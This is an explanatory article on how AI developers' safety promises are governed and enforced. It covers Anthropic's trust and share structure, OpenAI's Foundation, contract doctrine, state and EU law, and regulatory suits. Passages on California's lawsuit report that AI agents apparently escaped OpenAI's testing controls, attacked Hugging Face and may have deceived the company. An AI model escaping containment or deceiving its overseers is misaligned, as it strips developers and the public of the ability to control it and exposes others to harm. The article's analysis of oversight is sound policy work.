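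The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023, comes closest to the trustee with no shares. It has five seats for trustees who have no financial interest in the company and who choose their own successors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed four trustees in October: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

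According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees can elect and remove a majority of the board, but the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. They can't dismiss the chief executive, though the directors they elect could.

The directors chosen by the Trust can also lack a majority in practice. In early October the Trust had filled only three of its four board seats. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president; and an investor. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force. Amodei could therefore have won a vote that every director chosen by the Trust opposed.

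The founders' Class F share decides most shareholder votes, including who fills the three board seats that the Trust doesn't control. Four of the seven founders can decide an ordinary vote, Mint reported. All seven together own about 10% of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), so four of them would own less than 6%. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders.

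Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through Class A shares. If all seven voted the same way, they would have about 61%.

Anthropic's founders can overrule the Trust if employees join them, according to Mowshowitz. Employees vote through Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the company shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more votes to people who care about more than their own wealth. But these employees still work for the founders, and they may want their chosen charities to receive as much money as possible.

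The founders' control has no set end date. It starts to end once Founder LLC has had fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the company takes back the Class F share without payment 450 days later, about 18 months after the number of founders fell below three. The employees' special votes end at the same time, but the Trust keeps its power to elect directors.

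Class A shareholders will then choose the remaining directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that shareholders won't be able to replace these directors all at once, because the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms.

### What the founders must do and what they have only pledged

A founder loses their place in Founder LLC if they die, leave Anthropic, sell too many shares or are removed for cause, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. A founder can sell or give away up to 98% of the shares they held at the listing and keep their vote. At the offer price, the remaining 2% would be worth about $400 million.

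The founders' pledges to give away 80% of their shares are not binding, but fulfilling them would reduce what the founders gain from breaking a safety promise. If a risky release raised Anthropic's value by 1%, or about $15 billion at the offer price, the founders would together gain roughly $1.5 billion with their present shares, but only $300 million if they had already given away 80%. A founder who plans to give the shares away after the release still has a reason to want a higher price, even if only to give more to charity.

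Anthropic has kept one of its promises by giving its Public Benefit Fund 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. This transfers no control, because the shares carry no votes and Anthropic owns the subsidiary that holds them.

### OpenAI's Foundation

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI can intervene more directly than Anthropic's Trust, but it also has much more money at stake. On October 28, 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed the nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. This recapitalisation removed the 2019 cap on investors' returns. An earlier plan would also have ended the nonprofit's control, but OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities.

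The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can remove them at any time. In the recapitalisation, it received about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion, and a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change on several conditions:

- On safety and security matters, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
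- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's, whose meetings he may observe.
- OpenAI must notify Delaware's attorney general before making significant changes to its governance.
- OpenAI will stay in California.

The first condition is much stricter than the ordinary duty to balance interests, because it rules out profit as a reason to release a dangerous model. But it applies only if the directors recognise a decision as a safety matter, and they could present a shorter testing period as a scheduling question.

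At first, every Foundation director except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The conditions required only one more Foundation director who wasn't on the Group's board within a year, so most of the Foundation's directors could go on supervising themselves. The committee depends on the company for much of its information, although Transluce's unredacted assessment report will give it another source.

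These conditions protect OpenAI's mission more than its individual promises. For example, the committee could stop the release of a model that OpenAI had promised to hold back, but it has no equally clear power to make the company give researchers 20% of its compute.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board had full legal control of the company when it fired Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. The directors owed investors no duty to make a profit. Their only explanation was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

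Microsoft then offered jobs to OpenAI's employees, and more than 700 of about 770 threatened to accept unless the board resigned. Many of them had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, following what TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* described as a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff with valuable equity. Three of the four directors who voted to fire him lost their seats.

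Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI's employees had a vote on the board. But the employees could leave, taking most of the skill that made OpenAI worth controlling, and Microsoft could hire them.

If staff threaten to take a project to a rival, even a selfless board may back down. Suppose directors believe that stopping a project would prevent 100 units of harm, but see a 60% chance that the staff would restart it at a less careful rival, where it would do 200 units of harm (the figures are invented). The expected harm from stopping it is then 120 units, compared with 100 from letting it continue, so the directors should let it continue.

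The crisis is weaker evidence about what happens when a board enforces a safety promise. A later independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, led to the firing. The board also dismissed a popular chief executive with almost no explanation. Employees might more readily accept a two-month delay to one model, especially if the directors published the test it had failed. The power to halt a release, which OpenAI's committee has, may therefore be easier to use than the power to fire the chief executive.

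In 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that a crisis like OpenAI's couldn't happen at his company. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic as it designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she thought it could. At the time, the Trust elected one of Anthropic's five directors. It can now elect four of seven, so a confrontation is easier to imagine.

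Anthropic's employees also have a financial reason to resist a board decision to block a major release. Most existing shareholders can't sell all their shares for up to 180 days after the listing, although employees could sell up to 10% on the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If the board blocked a release during those months, employees' shares might lose value before they could sell them. Employees may object less later, once they have sold more of their shares.

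### Who could stop a profitable release?

*Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asks who at Anthropic could say no when its mission and commercial interests conflict. Suppose Anthropic or OpenAI is about to release a very profitable model that it had promised to hold back.

| Who could act | How | What it might cost them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive | Cancel the release | Some of his wealth and the company's lead |
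| Directors elected by the Trust | Outvote the other directors, and replace the chief executive if he refuses | A revolt by founders and staff |
| Anthropic's trustees | Replace directors who won't act | No money, but founders and staff could overrule the Trust |
| Anthropic's public shareholders | Sue, if they own enough shares | Legal fees and the profit from the release |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Halt the release | A conflict with the company's managers and other directors |
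| The OpenAI Foundation's board | Replace OpenAI Group's directors | A revolt by staff, and part of the Foundation's wealth |

On paper, OpenAI's committee has the quickest way to stop a model's release. At Anthropic, the directors elected by the Trust would have to agree to act. If they didn't, the trustees would have to find out and replace them, and by then the model might already be on sale.

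Anthropic's trustees have an advantage over OpenAI's Foundation because they would not lose money if the company halted a release. If halting a release cut OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.3 billion at the recapitalisation price, which it could otherwise spend on its charitable work. A board that cares about that work might persuade itself to allow the release.

But the directors whom Anthropic's trustees elect can own shares. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, owned 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offer price. A charitable fund he established had also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Christopher Liddell, who sits on the board's safety and risk committee, was considering a $3 million purchase. These sums are small compared with a founder's stake, but they make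 the directors less disinterested than the trustees.

Neither company's structure requires anyone to stop a release merely because it breaks a promise. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, when the Trust already existed. The company's policy required the board to approve such changes after consulting the Trust.

### Protection from shareholders, or from the founders?

Defenders of founder control worry most about the stock market. A fund that plans to hold Anthropic shares for six months has little reason to value a promise that protects people in ten years. With enough votes, such funds could replace some directors or support a takeover. The prospectus says the new structure makes both harder, as UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* notes, and describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

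The founders' record somewhat supports this argument. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands at great risk to its business. It has also chosen not to build image and video generators, which it considers commercially attractive, so it can use the compute for research and safety. No single founder controls the 50.1%, whereas Musk dominates SpaceX.

Founder control need not be bad for investors either. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed in America since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But the difference may arise because founders with the most promising companies find it easier to insist on extra votes, and the figures don't measure whether a company kept its promises to the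 public.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status might lead some investors to discount its shares. The shares sold above the expected range of $70 to $78 and opened at $111.50. Investors may admire the mission, or they may expect it to cost them very little, which should worry anyone relying on Anthropic to make large sacrifices.

Critics reply that the structure moves the commitment problem from shareholders to founders. Anthropic was still private when it gave up its pause pledge, so the stock market can't explain that decision. Its leaders were worried about competitors. Founders who believe the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead have a reason to break any promise that threatens its lead, and they would still have that reason if they gave away all their shares.

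Founder control also protects a company from shareholders who want it to be more careful. Activist investors at Meta, which Zuckerberg controls, raised children's safety at annual meetings for years, and the company resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

The founders' special share is therefore useful if they want to keep a promise and investors want them to break it. If the founders change their minds, the main internal check is the Trust and the directors it elects. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the trustees' backgrounds support his view. The trustees may be very good at spotting conflicts of interest but struggle to tell whether a safeguard works.

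Anthropic could strengthen this check without giving investors more power. Its charter could bar the company from weakening a published safety promise unless most of the directors elected by the Trust agreed and published their reasons. The directors could consult embedded evaluators on technical questions. They might still approve a bad change, but the founders could no longer release themselves from a promise on their own.

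## Which courts and regulators can enforce a promise?

If Anthropic's founders broke a rule in the company's charter, a shareholder could ask a Delaware court to stop them. Someone who took a job, bought a product or dropped a proposed law because of a promise on the company's website has much weaker rights. That person usually has to prove that the promise was part of a contract, that it would be unjust not to enforce it, or that it was a lie. Regulators can do more, particularly in California, where the law has required large developers to follow their own published safety rules since January 2026.

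### When a public pledge binds

A contract normally requires each side to give or promise something in return for what the other offers. Most readers of a safety pledge on a website give and promise nothing in return, so they have no contract to enforce. OpenAI's 2023 announcement did invite researchers to apply for jobs, but a court would probably look for the terms in the employment contract that each new hire signed. Such contracts often state that they replace anything the employer said earlier.

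A public promise can be a contract if it spells out an exchange. In 1891 the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised a £100 reward for anyone who used its inhaler as directed for two weeks and still caught influenza. The advertisement said the company had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill used the inhaler, fell ill and won her £100 in the English courts, because the advertisement told customers exactly what to do and what they would get. An AI developer could similarly offer $1 million to the first person who proves that it released a model without a particular test.

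Under the doctrine of *promissory estoppel*, a promise may bind even without an exchange because someone relied on it. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a court asks whether the promisor should have expected people to rely on the promise, whether somebody did, and whether only enforcement can avoid injustice. In *Grouse v. Group Health Plan* (1981), a pharmacist resigned from one job and turned down another because of an offer that Group Health then withdrew. The Minnesota Supreme Court let him recover what he had lost by giving up both jobs.

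A researcher who left a university for OpenAI's Superalignment team would have a harder case. She got the job, though perhaps not the promised compute. California courts require a clear promise, and OpenAI never said how to count the 20% of its compute that it had pledged. If she won, the court would probably compensate her for what she gave up. It would be unlikely to order OpenAI to provide the chips, so the research the pledge was meant to support still wouldn't happen.

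Legislators who drop an AI bill because of a company's promise are in an even weaker position to enforce it, although they can take up the bill again. General Motors obtained tax breaks from Ypsilanti Township in Michigan while telling officials that its Willow Run plant would keep people employed. In 1993, after the company decided to move production to Texas, a local judge ordered it to stay. An appeals court reversed the order the same year, reasoning that a company that exaggerates to win a concession has not necessarily made a promise.

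### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million in its early years, sued to enforce its founding promises. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken an understanding that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit working for the public benefit. OpenAI's lawyers answered that no binding agreement required this, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

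In May 2026, nine jurors in Oakland took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He filed in 2024 and said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023, but OpenAI persuaded the jurors that he should have known earlier. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.

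The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's founding promises were binding or whether the company had broken them. Time limits for suing are a particular problem when a developer abandons a promise gradually. If a researcher had sued over the 20% pledge in 2024, OpenAI could have answered that it had until July 2027 to provide the compute. If she waits until then, OpenAI may argue that she should have sued when it disbanded her team.

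The public cannot usually sue to make a charity follow its stated purpose, because that is the attorney general's job. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit, and his office wrote that Musk had not shown that joining would serve a compelling public interest, PYMNTS reported.

### How California turns promises into duties

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This requirement covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A developer that fails to follow its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Only the attorney general can sue for that penalty, so an employee or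 customer who notices a breach has to persuade him to act.

The Act lets the developer decide most of the framework's contents. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including defining dangerous capabilities, using outside assessors and protecting model weights. But the Act sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and never requires a pause. A developer that promised only to "consider" delaying a dangerous model could easily comply.

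A developer can also weaken its framework without anyone's approval. It must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change, but nothing in the Act clearly prevents it from acting on the new version before publishing it. It could relax a rule on November 1, release a model under the relaxed rule on November 10 and explain the change on December 1. The Act requires a summary of the model's risk assessments by the day of release, so outsiders might notice signs of the change, but customers would already be using the model.

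Developers can also make promises outside the framework that SB 53 requires. In December 2025 Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. The pledge to pause that it dropped two months later was in the voluntary policy, so SB 53 may not have applied to the change. Outsiders therefore have to check which document a safety promise appears in to know whether it has legal force in California.

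Even a promise inside the framework may be too vague to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk for cybersecurity, and its framework seemed to require safeguards against misaligned behaviour in such models. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It had reinterpreted its promise again, but this time the attorney general could sue and have a court decide whether that reading was right.

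California's legislators softened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and exempted false statements that a developer makes in good faith and with reasonable grounds.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 address the same subject. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious safety incident. It also allows higher fines for repeated violations.

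The European Union's AI Act goes further, because it imposes duties on developers regardless of what they have promised. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, even if they weaken their own frameworks. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply, and it can also order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

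A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Those that sign must write a safety framework, follow it and send it to the Commission's AI Office. They must also let qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is as safe as one they have already assessed or they search properly and find nobody suitable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

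| Law | In force | Outside audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Not required, though the developer must describe how it uses outsiders | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Not required | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Normally required by the code for the riskiest models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

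The American state laws are also less secure than the European one. Federal law can override SB 53, so Congress could replace it with something weaker. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

### California's case against OpenAI

The first big court test of a developer's safety assurances will probably rest on laws older than SB 53. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. Thirteen months earlier, he had announced in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that OpenAI's restructuring included concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

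In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta relies on public nuisance law and on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, and that its testing environments were secure enough to contain them. He says OpenAI then missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

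Bonta also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies and of continuing to test models despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That count is the company's own, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta complains that OpenAI has refused to give details and has answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

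The claim about misleading assurances most resembles a case about a broken promise. Under the Unfair Competition Law, California has to show that people were likely to be misled, but not that OpenAI meant to deceive them. OpenAI may argue that its statements were true in general, and that a description of safeguards can be true even if they fail. Much will depend on how specific the statements were and what staff knew when the company made them.

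The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise. Bonta argues that unsafe testing threatens so many people that the potential harm outweighs the testing's social value. If he wins on this claim, a developer that had said nothing about its safeguards could also be liable. By contrast, a ruling based only on OpenAI's assurances would give other companies a reason to say less.

California wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face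 Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

A court order could matter more than the penalties, because OpenAI can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes but would need a judge's permission to change the order.

### False statements and changes of plan

Suppose a developer announces in August that it tests every model in a sealed environment and will keep doing so next year. If it is testing some models elsewhere, its claim about current practice is false. The claim about next year is harder to challenge, because a developer that honestly intended to continue and changed its mind in December would have broken a promise without having lied in August.

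A promise can be a lie if the promisor never meant to keep it. In an 1885 English case, a company's directors had borrowed money supposedly to improve its buildings but really to pay debts. One of the judges, Lord Justice Bowen, wrote that the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". American courts follow the same principle, but a claimant needs evidence of what the promisor intended when making the promise.

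A July 2023 memo showing that OpenAI's managers never planned to set aside the compute for the 20% pledge would be very damaging, much more so than a 2024 memo showing that they had decided to spend it on products instead. OpenAI later assured senators that it was still upholding the pledge. That assurance is easier to test than the pledge itself because it described what the company was doing at the time. People who rely on a long-term promise should ask about it regularly, since each answer is a new statement that may be true or false.

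The FTC, which sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, also protects consumers from unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. In September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News) reports that the investigation began that summer. A senior official told ABC News that the investigation covers deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, and that the agency could formally demand information. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) notes that the FTC has not said whether it has found any violations.

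The FTC generally cannot fine a company the first time it deceives people. It usually obtains an order that forbids the company from doing so again, and can seek fines if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its promises about users' privacy, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. A similar order against an AI developer could turn a vague safety assurance into a lasting legal duty.

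The FTC has also acted against a company for changing a promise retroactively. Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons for children, promised not to share its customers' personal information, then rewrote its privacy policy and applied the new version to information it already held. In 2004 the FTC called this unfair because customers had provided the information under the old promise. The same reasoning might help a customer who uploaded data to an AI company because of its privacy terms, but it would do little for a researcher who changed jobs because of a safety pledge, since the FTC protects consumers.

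Individual states are bringing deception cases too. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally, asking for up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). On October 14 eight other attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). These cases concern a product people already use, so they should be easier to prove than a claim about research that never took place.

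### What investors can claim

Investors who bought shares in Anthropic's initial public offering in November can sue over an important false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to mislead them. American law shields many corporate forecasts from such suits, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering.

Courts are less likely to hold a company liable for broad statements about its values. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in August 2010 after breaking the company's ethics code, and investors later claimed that the code had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because the code described the company's aspirations. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's statement that it aims to develop AI responsibly would be hard to sue over.

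More specific claims can lead to expensive lawsuits. Massey Energy, an American coal company, told investors that safety was its first priority and published accident rates that made its mines look unusually safe. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, investors sued. A judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million. A developer that publishes test results or describes its monitoring in detail takes a similar risk if the information is false, which is a good reason to give such claims more weight than a mission statement.

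But investors can claim only for money they have lost on their shares. Suppose a developer secretly skips a promised test, releases a model a month early and sees its share price rise. Shareholders have nothing to claim unless the secret comes out and the price falls. People harmed by the model could not sue under securities law, although they might have a claim for negligence.

### Fines and revenue

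Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or almost $130,000 a minute. At that rate, it takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty per violation under SB 53, in about eight minutes, and New York's maximum of $3 million in 23 minutes. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual revenue, which equals 11 days' revenue, or about $2 billion if the company took in $68 billion in a year. The EU bases the fine on the previous financial year, so for a company growing as quickly as Anthropic, the maximum would be well below 3% of current revenue.

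As with a contractual forfeit, a fine deters a breach only if the fine multiplied by the chance of proving the breach exceeds the developer's gain. Suppose a developer would gain a hypothetical $500 million by releasing a model early in breach of its framework. A $2 billion fine would deter it if the chance of proof were more than one in four. Even if proof were certain, a $1 million fine would be too small unless a court found more than 500 separate violations.

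How courts count violations can matter more than the amount of each penalty. In California's suit, the penalties would total $400,000 if the judge counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, but $5 billion if she counted a million misled customers the same way. California's courts have sometimes found very large numbers of violations. They counted hundreds of thousands of misleading communications in Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic implants and ordered the company to pay $302 million, at $1,250 a violation.

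A developer also risks legal costs, bad publicity and a court order, all of which could cost it more than a $1 million fine. But it faces most of these consequences only if someone discovers the breach.

### How a breach would come to light

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. However, most kinds of reportable incident require that someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has occurred. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could dispute at length whether the attack met that test.

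The public won't see these reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. The state will publish only anonymised summaries, beginning in 2027. Developers must also regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The attorney general may learn that a particular company is breaking its framework, but a customer or recruit can't use the reports to find out.

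Employees are therefore still the most likely people to expose a broken promise. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior that it has violated the Act or created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If such an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must meet a demanding standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

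These rules might help the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026. If Tomek Korbak gave his warnings about monitoring to a manager with power to act on them, and they described a danger that SB 53 covers, OpenAI could have to prove that it had an independent reason for firing him. But Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over what he told METR, an outside evaluator. If that was the reason, this part of SB 53 may not protect him, because it doesn't list outside evaluators among the people to whom employees may safely report.

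Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and tell directors about the reports at least quarterly. This could help directors who want to enforce a promise but depend on managers for information. The Act does not protect contractors, and embedded evaluators have to rely on their agreements for protection.

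The US Securities and Exchange Commission also pays whistleblowers who report securities violations 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. An award from a large penalty could make up for what an engineer with valuable unvested shares would lose by speaking out. SB 53 offers no such reward, so an employee has more to gain from reporting that her employer misled investors than from reporting that it endangered the public.

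### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and ensure they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. An internal team must check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator must assess them independently, and a committee of independent directors must oversee the process.

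The accord asks for an outside audit, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are supposed to meet regularly to agree on standards. Until they agree, an auditor might be able to satisfy the accord by reading policies for a week rather than running tests for six months.

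The accord is only morally binding and provides no penalty for a company that breaks it. It states that turning its terms into law may make sense as the technology develops. In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

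Until then, deception law may give the accord some force. If a company told customers that an outside auditor had approved its controls when none had, the FTC or a state could sue over the false statement. If the company dismissed its auditor and said so publicly, it would have broken the accord without deceiving anyone. Customers might leave, but a regulator would need some other law to act against the company.
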